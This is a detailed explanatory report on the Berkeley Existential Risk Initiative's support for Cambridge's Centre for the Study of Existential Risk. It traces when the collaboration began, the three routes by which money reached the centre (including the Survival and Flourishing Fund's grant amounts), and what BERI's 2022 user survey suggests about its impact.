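# BERI's collaboration with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

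## What are BERI and CSER, and why would a university centre need an outside charity?

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that supports university researchers who study existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. It hires people for them, buys what they need and pays the bills. One of its early partners was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies these risks.

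CSER goes back to 2011, when the philosopher Huw Price met Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price was startled that someone so established in the computer industry took the dangers of AI seriously. He later spoke to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, at Cambridge, and they arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture there. According to the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with the same risks, the three men agreed then to set up a centre. CSER had a website by June 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015. CSER's *About us* page lists a full-time team of fourteen and four areas of research: AI, biological risks, environmental risks, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. The centre now belongs to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023.

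Much of CSER's work is bringing people together. By its own count, the centre has held more than thirty workshops, and it helped to organise a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter on AI safety with thousands of signatures. Its staff of fourteen presumably have a lot of bookings, invoices and odd jobs to handle on top of their research.

BERI is younger and started much smaller. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017 and was at first its unpaid executive director, wanting to spend no more than a day a week on it. The other staff were a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. Sawyer Bernath then took over. The *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says Bernath ran BERI from 2020, while the *Sawyer Bernath* profile at the research organisation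 FAR.AI dates the job from 2019 to 2024. Bernath most likely joined in 2019 and became head early the next year. A 2026 job advert from BERI names Elizabeth Cooper as executive director.

### The problem BERI set out to solve

BERI gave the fullest early account of its purpose in a 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker. It argued that many people who work on existential risk have university jobs, and that large institutions find it hard to hire someone for a short task or decide quickly whether to pay for something. A small charity with few restrictions on its spending could do both. By serving several research groups at once, it could also build up a pool of contractors that no single group could keep busy.

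BERI had completed two jobs, both for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI had arranged its first conference at short notice and outside office hours, when university staff could not help with the setup, so BERI hired an event coordinator. The other job was CHAI's website, which Smitha Milli, an incoming PhD student, had built and maintained. BERI lent CHAI a web developer while CHAI was hiring its own through the university, and Milli reported that requests were now usually finished the same day.

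The proposal justifies having a charity do these small tasks partly on the grounds that they take up researchers' time. A doctoral student who spends an hour on a web page has an hour less for AI safety. Young academics also have little career incentive to do some larger tasks, such as turning a published result into software that other people can use, because their careers depend on papers. A contractor who wants a job in industry may be glad to do that work. BERI also made a case about morale, arguing that researchers work better when they can see someone going out of their way to help them.

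The Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund for work of this kind, was the first funder to back the idea. It paid BERI $14,838 on 21 March 2017, a month after BERI was incorporated and before it had any record to judge. Critch had asked for $50,000. The fund's manager explained in its *March 2017* payout note that this was all the money the fund had, and that the EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund supplied the rest. The idea appealed to the manager because a body independent of any university could help several organisations and move faster than a university could. The manager based the decision on the idea making sense and on knowing Critch and trusting him to carry it out, and expected a check after a year or two to show how useful it had been.

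Open Philanthropy followed in July 2017 with a grant of $403,890. This matched BERI's budget for its basic plan, which allotted $162,490 to core operations and $241,400 to contractors working with CHAI, each over a year and a half. The grant did not cover a further $245,810 that BERI had suggested for extra work. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017), the note published with the grant, sets out Open Philanthropy's "impression" that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. Open Philanthropy also thought it plausible that BERI could later support other universities the way it was supporting CHAI.

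This diagnosis rested on two anecdotes, the word of satisfied users and the judgement of two funders. Nobody had measured how long a university takes to hire, for example, a copy editor. Still, the complaint is familiar, and the people making it were in a position to know. Later users made it too. In a survey BERI ran in January 2022, one anonymous respondent praised BERI for help with processes that are "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible".

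Cambridge may have had the same trouble, but this is an inference. CHAI is part of an American public university, and the 2017 proposal does not mention CSER. BERI was then helping only people who worked on AI safety, because that was its leaders' field, though it left open a move into other existential risks. Three of CSER's four research areas would have fallen partly or wholly outside those limits. The closest match to CSER in the proposal is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another British university centre for the study of existential risk. Its director of research, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, hoped that Oxford could benefit from BERI as the charity's capacity grew, and a few small projects were already in development. At least one British centre therefore saw some use for an American charity's help.

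In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, Bernath, writing as sawyer (2022), considered it unlikely that research on existential risk is unusually hard to administer. Peter Wildeford suggested in reply that, within effective altruism, a far larger share of work on the long-term future happens at universities than of work on poverty or animals. If Wildeford is right, BERI's niche exists because of where this research is done, and any university department would recognise the obstacles.

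### How a request works

BERI calls its standing arrangement with a research group a university collaboration. Groups can apply to become partners when BERI holds an open call. In July 2023, for example, BERI invited research groups and individual academics to apply for a trial collaboration, and promised those it selected free services that would be difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels. BERI already listed Cambridge among its partners' universities in May 2020, when it opened applications to a wider set of groups.

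BERI's help is mostly mundane. The 2023 call mentions equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel, and experts hired for research support. Bernath's 2022 post adds software engineers, graphic designers and copy editors, contractors in other countries, monthly software subscriptions, purchases from suppliers that the university does not support, and a research assistant hired for a month at two days' notice. Hardly any of this is expensive or rare, but researchers lack a quick way to pay for it.

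Suppose a CSER researcher has a report due in three weeks and wants a copy editor, but the university would need longer than that to approve a new supplier.

A researcher starts the process by asking BERI for help. In 2017, partners came to BERI with a need they had already identified, and the two sides discussed whether BERI could meet it. Once a contractor was in place, the process could be even more informal. Milli, for example, emailed the web developer directly.

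BERI then decides whether to take the job on. As a charity, it has to spend its money on its charitable purpose, which here means reducing existential risk, so it could not pay to edit a researcher's unrelated personal writing. The 2017 proposal describes a stricter test, in which the executive director consulted advisers and vetted every task for its "impact and replaceability". The proposal does not define replaceability, but it probably means whether the task would get done without BERI. For the copy editor, then, BERI would ask whether the report matters and whether Cambridge could find somebody in time. An executive director with a handful of clients can do this for each request, but once BERI had dozens of partners, routine purchases such as software subscriptions probably got a much lighter check.

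If the answer is yes, BERI finds the editor and signs the contract itself. Its standard policy in 2017 was to try people out on small projects, typically for two months, before giving them larger ones, and it budgeted for several trials per role. It could still hire someone at two days' notice, because a short job carries little risk and can serve as the trial. BERI also takes over the legal work from the university. In 2026 it advertised for a deputy director to handle contractor agreements, employment and tax rules, intellectual property and payments across borders. BERI can be quick because it specialises in this paperwork and has fewer internal rules than a university, though having a partner in Britain adds to the paperwork.

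Last, BERI pays the editor, normally from money it holds for that partner or project. The 2017 proposal treats the CHAI money as a separate budget, within which BERI could move funds to whichever role seemed most valuable. The 2026 advert mentions "per-project budgets" and lists reimbursements among the deputy director's tasks, so a researcher can sometimes pay first and claim the money back. The services are free to the researcher, but somebody still has to fund the editor. For example, BERI posted a job notice in 2026 for a part-time research assistant at one of its partners, a robotics safety laboratory at Princeton. The job was for ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour, for six months at first. That comes to roughly $9,000 to $13,000, and any extension depended on successful fundraising.

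Under the 2017 proposal, BERI would record the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, the hours its contractors worked and how satisfied the researchers were. It would share these records with funders in confidence but not put them on its website. If BERI kept to that plan, it may well have a full, unpublished list of what it did for CSER.

### Three routes by which money could reach CSER

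In the copy-editor example, BERI pays the editor and CSER gets an edited report, so no money goes to Cambridge. This is **collaboration spending**, money that BERI holds and spends itself for a partner group. In a real case from another university, Open Philanthropy granted BERI $210,000 for stipends in a summer research fellowship run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

A **BERI grant** is money that BERI gives to another organisation to spend. BERI began making grants within months of its founding. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that it announced a grants programme in September 2017, with $100,000 each for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute. That December, Tallinn gave the programme about $5 million, so CSER's co-founder was also the main source of the money BERI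 gave away. In August 2019 BERI announced that others would take over its role in making grants from Tallinn's donations. Much of that work passed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for donors and started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI's own programme.

A **direct gift** to CSER does not involve BERI. The donor gives through the university's own channels, which for American donors can include Cambridge in America, the US charity that receives donations for the University of Cambridge.

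A BERI grant or a direct gift adds to the centre's funds, but the university's rules on hiring and purchasing presumably apply once the money is in a university account, so the copy editor may be as hard to engage as before. Only collaboration spending avoids those rules. A thousand dollars held at BERI could therefore be more useful to a researcher in a hurry than the same sum held at Cambridge, though less useful for something like a permanent academic post, which only the university can offer.

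It is also easy to confuse the routes when adding up the money. If a donor gives BERI $100,000 and BERI grants it to a university centre, it can appear once as a donation and again as a grant. SFF's lists need particular care because the fund has recommended money both to BERI and to other organisations. An award meant to benefit CSER could go to BERI, to be spent on the centre's behalf, or to the university as a direct gift. To tell which, readers need to check the receiving charity (the legal body that takes in the grant) as well as the project's name.

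## When did the collaboration begin, what did it support, and how did it change?

BERI was working with at least one research group at Cambridge by May 2020. When it invited new groups to apply that month, BERI said it had already provided over $1 million of administrative and operational support on projects with groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. It did not name those groups or say when it began working with them.

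The Cambridge group was very probably CSER. An AI-generated abstract of BERI's *Mission* (2021), a page from the charity's website, lists CHAI, CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as examples of academic partners, one for each university in the 2020 call. A machine-written abstract is not an ideal source, but CSER is unlikely to appear in it by chance. BERI may also have helped other people at Cambridge, such as those at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which works on AI and shares some researchers with CSER.

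### Narrowing down the start date

The collaboration probably started between spring 2018 and spring 2020. It could have begun up to a year earlier, but in its 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI sought staff for its collaboration with CHAI.

Timelines Wiki gives some reason to prefer the later dates, because it has no entry for CSER. Its compiler, Issa Rice, relied mainly on BERI's blog and reports, and followed them up to April 2018. Rice recorded even small things, such as BERI commissioning Michael Keenan to work on a tool that converts Google Docs files for use on blogs. BERI may have been doing small jobs for Cambridge without announcing them, but it would probably have mentioned a new partnership with a well-known British centre in an update.

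CSER's own reports support the same conclusion, though less strongly. CSER published a report to its management board in late 2018, and its *Six Month Report* (2019) continues the account to April 2019. Neither report mentions BERI in its descriptions of CSER's staff, visitors, partners and events. Yet CSER did credit other supporters, even for minor contributions such as another Cambridge centre's in-kind help with an art exhibition and a business school centre's joint funding of one researcher's work. If BERI was already helping, the help was probably small. But these reports were meant to show the board what CSER had achieved in research and policy, so they would not normally list support such as a software subscription.

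One possible point of contact with BERI was in June 2018, when Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin of CSER met "collaborators and donors" in San Francisco, near Berkeley. CSER did not name the collaborators or donors.

Some time after January 2019, Open Philanthropy also gave BERI $150,000 to help it establish new collaborations. CSER could have been one of the new partners, but Open Philanthropy named only CHAI.

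If BERI published an exact start date for the collaboration, it is most likely in one of the activity updates it wrote after April 2018. The annual reports on BERI's *Transparency* page go back only to 2020, and the collaboration was already under way by May of that year.

### Who and what did BERI pay for?

BERI must have given Cambridge some support, since it included the university in a total for support already given, but it is much harder to establish what that support was. Neither BERI's calls for applicants nor CSER's lists of staff and events from 2018 and 2019 name anyone BERI hired for CSER or any project it supported there.

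This is partly a result of how BERI works. In a recruitment post, BERI's deputy director said that everyone outside its tiny core team is embedded at one of the research groups it supports. A BERI employee could therefore spend every working day with CSER and look to outsiders like any other member of the centre. BERI also protects its partners' anonymity. When it surveyed 58 people from its 14 university collaborations in January 2022, it removed or censored remarks that could identify respondents. If CSER was still a partner then, at least one person there received the survey.

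The collaboration may well have started with AI risk, because BERI's first jobs were for CHAI, an AI safety group, and CSER had AI projects that could have used help. In January 2019 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues ran a workshop on AI safety, with more than twenty papers, at one of the field's main conferences. By April Avin had run more than a dozen exercises in which participants, some of them from leading AI labs, explored possible AI scenarios. That month Avin also co-led a two-day workshop on ways to build trust in AI development. BERI could have handled the travel, bookings and invoices for events like these, but there is no evidence that it did.

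BERI could also have helped with the rest of CSER's work. Its stated purpose in 2017 already covered existential risks in general, and by 2020 it was inviting applications for "long-termist" projects, which aim to improve humanity's long-run future. That description is broad enough to include CSER's research on biological and environmental risks, though again no source connects BERI to a particular project.

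### Two research assistants who may have had nothing to do with BERI

A research assistant at CSER in 2021 is the most tempting candidate for the list. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* payout report includes $6,917 for an assistant to Avin and Jess Whittlestone, another CSER researcher. Both researchers worked on AI, but this project was about COVID-19. They wanted to use the lessons of the pandemic to give institutions a lasting reason to prepare for global catastrophes.

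Whittlestone and Avin hoped to do this by influencing how people would remember the pandemic. They had done some preliminary research on the Holocaust, and believed that novels, films, museums and school curricula had helped spread anti-fascist norms over decades. They expected their own project to take ten years or more. Asya Bergal, who wrote up the grant for the fund, agreed with their case for the work but expected historical narratives to be very hard to shape.

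A short contract for a research assistant is exactly the kind of thing BERI handles. However, the fund lists Whittlestone and Avin as the recipients, and Bergal does not mention BERI. Elsewhere in the same report, the fund does identify BERI as the route for two grants:

- $48,000 went to CHAI, to pay for the research engineers Cody Wild and Steven Wang.
- $60,000 went to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, for stipends, small grants to graduate students, a conference and other costs.

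So the fund was willing to name BERI when BERI was involved. Different fund managers wrote up the three grants, and Bergal may have left out an administrative detail. But without a source linking BERI to the assistant, BERI should not get the credit.

A smaller grant from the previous year, for AI work, raises the same question. The Long-Term Future Fund's November 2020 payout report lists a $4,455 grant to Sam Clarke to support Whittlestone's work on "mid-term AI impacts". Whittlestone had joined CSER by April 2019 for a project on AI policy and ethics, in collaboration with the Leverhulme Centre. The fund's entry does not mention BERI or CSER. The two grants show that CSER's researchers needed short-term help and could raise small sums for it, but they might have managed that without BERI.

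### BERI hands over most of its grantmaking

For about its first year, BERI was as much a grantmaker as a service provider. The largest grant in the Timelines Wiki chronology is $800,000 in January 2018 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which wanted to buy a permanent venue. That was more than three times what BERI had budgeted for contractors at CHAI. None of the grants in the chronology, which ends in April 2018, went to Cambridge.

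The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) then took over most of this work. It held a grant round in September 2019 and planned to give away between $0.8 million and $1.5 million in the next one, in the first half of 2020. At the time, it could make grants only to charities, so anyone else with a project had to join an existing charity, start one, or find one willing to sponsor them.

Under this rule, a CSER researcher could not apply to SFF as an individual, so a charity had to receive any award, and either BERI or the university could do so. After the handover, BERI was much less likely to fund CSER itself, but it was still useful for holding money from other funders.

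### More partners, and no more mention of Cambridge

With less grantmaking to do, BERI put more effort into services. Its May 2020 call was open to individual researchers as well as groups, and offered help to people trying out new ways of working during the pandemic. CSER's team had adapted to working fully remotely, according to the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* for May to September 2020.

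BERI repeated the call in each of the next three years, giving a running total of its support to university groups since 2017 and examples of where those groups were.

| Call | Applications due | Support since 2017 | Universities named |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERI, 2020 | No date given | Over $1 million | Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge |
| BERI, 2021 | 20 June | Over $2 million | Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge "and elsewhere" |
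| BERI, 2022 | 26 June | Over $4 million | Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT "and elsewhere" |
| BERI, 2023 | 31 August | Over $6 million | Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT "and more" |

BERI no longer listed Cambridge among its examples in 2022, but this does not show that the collaboration with CSER ended between the summers of 2021 and 2022. BERI was describing everything it had done since 2017, so the totals in 2022 and 2023 still included its earlier work at Cambridge, whether or not the collaboration was continuing. The phrases "and elsewhere" and "and more" could also cover universities that BERI did not name.

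BERI's growth suggests a more ordinary explanation. It had provided roughly $1 million of support in its first three years and added about $5 million in the next three, so Cambridge could have received as much help as before and still become a small part of the total. Stanford and MIT may also have meant more to the people BERI hoped to attract. The change is some evidence that Cambridge had become less prominent among BERI's partners, but weak evidence that CSER had stopped being one.

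From 2021 onwards, a BERI partner "at Cambridge" could have been a group other than CSER. In the same payout report as the COVID-19 grant, the Long-Term Future Fund listed an award of up to $200,000 to David Krueger's new AI safety group, which belonged to a Cambridge machine learning laboratory.

CSER may also have needed BERI less as its own staff grew. In late 2018 it appointed a research project administrator and recruited an academic programme manager. CSER (2021) reported that a second programme manager, Paul Ingram, arrived towards the end of 2021. These staff could take on some of the organising that a researcher might otherwise have sent to BERI. But because they held university posts, they would still have had to follow Cambridge's hiring and purchasing rules, so the original reason for using BERI remained.

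The process for new partners became more formal over the same period. The 2023 call was for "trial" collaborators, and in October of that year Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 to enlarge BERI's 2024 cohort, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*. An existing partner such as CSER would presumably not have had to reapply, so its absence from a new cohort would not mean much either.

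BERI has not given an end date for its work with CSER in any of these calls or on its Transparency page. The annual reports on that page, which BERI describes as summaries of all its activities, cover 2020 to 2023 and are the best place to look for a change in CSER's status during those years. BERI updated the page's donor list in July 2025 but had not added a 2024 report, so if the collaboration ended after 2023, there may be no public notice of it.

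### BERI in 2025 and 2026

An older, undated version of BERI's home page describes collaboration with university research groups as the charity's "primary focus". On the 2026 version, BERI offers both university collaborations and fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity legally and financially hosts a project that has no charity of its own. BERI provides financial management, personnel services, grant administration and help with legal compliance. It still aims to reduce existential risk, and now also lists AI safety as a focus.

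BERI has also become much bigger. It reports more than $33 million of programme spending since 2017, though this is not comparable with the totals in the earlier calls, which covered only support for university groups. It gives the number of groups and projects it has supported as more than 150 in one place on the page and more than 115 in another. Either way, CSER would be one of many partners, whereas in 2020 it was probably one of a handful. The core team has hardly grown. The deputy director's post advertised only the second core hire in five years.

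Fiscal sponsorship is unlikely to matter much to CSER, which already has a legal home in the university. It could suit a CSER researcher who wanted to start something outside Cambridge without first setting up a charity. The university collaborations are still the relevant service for the centre's ordinary needs, and BERI was running them in 2026, when it advertised the research assistant's job at Princeton. It is unclear whether CSER still uses them. BERI's 2026 home page shows its featured collaborations as images and does not name any partner in the text.

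## How much money was involved, and what difference did the help make?

Jaan Tallinn gave at least $57,000 for BERI's work with CSER: $20,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) first round of 2020 and $37,000 in the first round of 2021. Both times, SFF listed BERI as the receiving charity and the collaboration with CSER as the purpose, so the money was for BERI to hold and spend. The 2020 entry also confirms that CSER was a BERI partner that year, when BERI's own call for applicants mentioned only "Cambridge".

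SFF's rounds directed far more to CSER without BERI. The table lists every sum for the centre or for the collaboration.

| SFF round | Donor | Amount | Receiving charity | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | SFF | $40,000 | University of Cambridge | Direct gift |
| 2019, fourth quarter | SFF | $50,000 | Cambridge in America | Direct gift |
| 2019, fourth quarter | Jaan Tallinn | $20,000 | Cambridge in America | Direct gift |
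| 2020, first half | Jaan Tallinn | $20,000 | BERI | Collaboration spending |
| 2021, first half | Jaan Tallinn | $37,000 | BERI | Collaboration spending |
| 2021, first half | Jaan Tallinn | $145,000 | Cambridge in America | Direct gift |

The direct gifts total $255,000, and BERI's share of the whole is a little under a fifth. Tallinn's $20,000 gift from late 2019 is listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), but not in SFF's full list of grants, which omits everything Tallinn gave in that round. EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* entry puts CSER's SFF funding at over $200,000 by June 2022, which is consistent with the direct gifts with or without the $20,000.

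The 2019 gifts are the most likely to be miscounted as BERI support. SFF's first money came from BERI, so the $90,000 it gave CSER that year had probably passed through BERI's accounts. But BERI had handed over the decision by then. SFF chose CSER, and Cambridge received the money and spent it under its own rules. Tallinn's $20,000 went to Cambridge in America and did not involve BERI. Including the 2019 gifts would almost triple the total for BERI's support, to $167,000.

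The table leaves out a few other Cambridge gifts from Tallinn because SFF does not list them under CSER. In 2021 he gave $1 million to David Krueger's research group, also through Cambridge in America. In 2024 he gave the university $280,000 for its AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme. That year he also gave a personal scholarship of $16,000 to Haydn Belfield, who had met donors on CSER's behalf in 2018. CSER may have benefited from some of this money.

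### How SFF sets the amounts, and whether the money arrived

SFF uses the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". A small group of assessors, called Recommenders, reads the applications. For each one, a Recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at different levels of funding. For example, the first $20,000 for a project might be very valuable because it pays for a research assistant, and the next $20,000 much less so. The donors similarly estimate how much they want to rely on each Recommender. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the donors' money to the Recommenders, and the donors adjust the results.

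Six Recommenders took part in the first round of 2021. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), the system favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, though any Recommender can veto a project's place on the published list. The $37,000 could therefore reflect one Recommender's enthusiasm, with the other five indifferent.

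The published figures are also recommendations, and SFF warned that some grants might not happen if the donors found them too difficult or slow to finalise. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* profile, which the fundraising software company compiled from US tax returns, lists a $20,000 payment from Founders Pledge Inc to BERI in 2020 for "general support of BERI/CSER collaboration". According to ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc* page, this charity runs a donor-advised fund, to which donors give money and then direct where it goes. That would explain why Tallinn's name is not on the payment.

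In 2021 Founders Pledge paid BERI $1,596,000 for six purposes, including CSER, without giving a figure for each. Tallinn's recommendations for BERI in SFF's two rounds that year were $37,000, $478,000, $333,000, $253,000 and $248,000. These total $1,349,000, which is $247,000 less than the payment. Tallinn had given BERI exactly $247,000 in SFF's last round of 2020, and CHAI (2020) announced it only on 20 December, so the payment could easily have been made in 2021. The six sums match the total to the nearest thousand dollars, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the $37,000 was almost certainly paid in full.

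### CSER was a small customer

In SFF's first round of 2021, Tallinn gave $37,000 for the BERI collaboration, and CSER received $145,000 through Cambridge in America. About a fifth of the $182,000 total went through BERI. In 2020, the $20,000 for BERI was the only money for CSER in either of SFF's rounds.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute relied on BERI much more heavily. In the same 2021 round, Tallinn gave $478,000 to the institute's collaboration with BERI, and Jed McCaleb, the other donor, gave $17,000, for a total of $495,000, more than thirteen times CSER's figure. BERI was also to receive $270,000 for AI governance work connected with the institute. SFF listed no direct gift to the institute in that round. Stanford's group had $347,000 through BERI.

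SFF did not publish reasons for individual amounts, so the gap has several possible explanations. The Oxford institute may have found its university harder to work with, had more projects that suited contractors, or asked for more money. Most of CSER's SFF money went to the University of Cambridge.

SFF's list has no entries after 2021 for the BERI-CSER collaboration or for CSER directly. SFF's donors kept funding BERI's work with other groups, including $631,000 for CHAI in the first half of 2023. CSER may have stopped asking, or the Recommenders may have preferred other applications.

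### Looking for CSER in BERI's accounts

SFF's figures cover money coming in to BERI. The charity's Form 990 tax returns are little help in working out what it spent on CSER, because the form sorts spending by type rather than by partner. BERI spent $3,434,694 in 2022, including $1,018,204 on outside services, $725,737 on ordinary salaries and $323,968 on travel, according to Intellispect, a website that republishes data from these returns. The outside services figure would include any payments to contractors for CSER, along with payments to all other contractors. BERI's description of that year's collaborations names Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Stanford and UMass Amherst, "and several others", which may include Cambridge.

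The returns give slightly more information about BERI's grants, but there is no public sign that CSER ever received one. In 2022, BERI gave $91,121 to two American organisations, neither connected with CSER. It gave another $298,299 to organisations or individuals abroad, whom Intellispect does not list. A British university could be among them. However, BERI reported in the same return that it was closing its grants programme and passing on the leftover money, which makes a new grant to Cambridge unlikely. Grantable counts two grants in 2023, totalling $66,000, but seems to leave out foreign recipients.

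The years before 2022 are a better place to look, because Intellispect lists 18 BERI grants since 2018, worth $5,923,837, and nearly all of that money must have gone out by then. BERI's Transparency page links to audited accounts for 2017 and 2020 to 2023, and to accounts for 2019 that an accountant reviewed but did not audit. It has none for 2018, when BERI was still an active grantmaker.

The $57,000 is a minimum for what donors provided. BERI names donors only with their explicit permission and adds the rest together, so someone else could have given money for CSER privately. A gift publicly listed as general support can also be meant for a specific partner. SFF listed the $247,000 from late 2020 as general support for BERI, but CHAI announced that it was for BERI's collaboration with CHAI. Some of BERI's money, such as the $150,000 from Open Philanthropy for new collaborations, was not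 tied to any one partner, so part of it could have gone to CSER.

BERI probably had little unrestricted money to spare. At the end of 2022, donors had restricted $5.1 million of its $5.8 million in net assets. If the position was similar in 2020 and 2021, a partner without an earmarked donation would have been competing for a small amount. Even if CSER's true figure was several times $57,000, it would still be small compared with the $19.6 million in grants that BERI received between 2020 and 2024, by Grantable's count.

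### Tallinn's two roles

Tallinn co-founded CSER and was BERI's largest known donor. According to the EA Forum's entry on BERI, he had given it more than $7 million by July 2022, compared with more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy. All the publicly disclosed money for the BERI-CSER collaboration came from Tallinn. All the direct gifts in the table very likely did too, since SFF's own money in 2019 began as his donations to BERI.

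BERI's founder, Andrew Critch, also established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop the S-Process. He was one of the Recommenders in the late 2019 round that gave CSER $70,000.

Tallinn's donations are weaker evidence that the collaboration was worthwhile than grants from someone with no stake in CSER or BERI would be, because he was a founder of CSER and already believed in both organisations. His continued support was public, and there was nothing improper about it. The Recommenders also influenced the final amounts, which show little sign of favouritism. CSER's $182,000 was about 2% of the $9.5 million that Tallinn gave in the first round of 2021, and only two of his 27 grants were smaller than the $37,000 for BERI's work with CSER.

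The increase from $20,000 to $37,000 is mildly encouraging, because Tallinn and the Recommenders would have had some reason to hold back if BERI had left the first sum unspent or CSER had been unhappy with the service. But different Recommenders may have assessed the two applications, and the amounts are small enough that one person's opinion could account for the difference.

### Did the help make a difference?

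At the $35 to $50 an hour that BERI advertised for its Princeton research assistant in 2026, $57,000 would pay for 28 to 41 weeks of full-time work, not counting taxes and overheads. That would be a useful addition for a centre with a team of fourteen, though a modest one when spread over two years.

Whether CSER would have managed without it is harder to say. The best evidence comes from the January 2022 survey by BERI, which drew 28 replies from the 58 people it went to. BERI asked them to think about their projects that had received its help. On average, they reported that:

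- 35% of the projects would probably not have happened without BERI
- 54% would still have happened, but more slowly or with more of the respondent's time and effort
- 1% were slower or more difficult because of BERI.

That leaves roughly a tenth of projects for which BERI made no difference. The 1% comes from one person, who answered 20%. The other 22 people who answered that question said zero.

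Respondents commented warmly on BERI's speed, its willingness to support experiments and how little administration it required of them. One doubted that they could have set up their organisation without BERI. In half of the ten published comments, the respondent specifically praised their contact at BERI, which suggests that much of the value came from a few capable employees and could have been lost if they left.

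Only four people answered the question about what they disliked. One could think of nothing, and another wished there were more of BERI. A third found its advice "generally 90% good" but thought they would sometimes have done better to follow their own intuition. The most substantial complaint came from someone who had left their organisation, lost access to BERI's help as a result and had to move their operations elsewhere. Because the service is attached to a research group, anyone on a short university contract could face the same problem.

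These are impressive results for an administrative service, but they probably overstate how much BERI helped. BERI ran the survey itself and chose mostly people it had helped recently. Respondents were getting this help for free and had good reason to want it to continue. They also had to guess what would have happened to their projects without it, and people can easily underestimate how often they would have found another way.

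Thirty people did not reply. If none of their projects had depended on BERI, the average would fall from 35% to about 17%, or one project in six. Non-response alone could therefore account for about half of the result, but not all of it.

Another weakness of the averages, which BERI pointed out, is that they give every respondent equal weight, however many projects each had. If one researcher had a single project that depended entirely on BERI, and another had twenty projects, two of which did, the average of their answers would be 55%, but only three of the 21 projects, or 14%, would have needed BERI. The averages could be too high or too low, and BERI did not publish the project counts needed to correct them.

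BERI also did not ask whether the projects were any good. A workshop can depend completely on BERI's help and still do nothing to reduce existential risk. The survey is evidence about whether BERI's services led to more research activity. Any estimate of how much that activity reduced existential risk depends on what one thinks of the research.

The survey has no separate result for CSER because the replies were anonymous. Thirty people did not reply, so it is quite possible that nobody from Cambridge answered.
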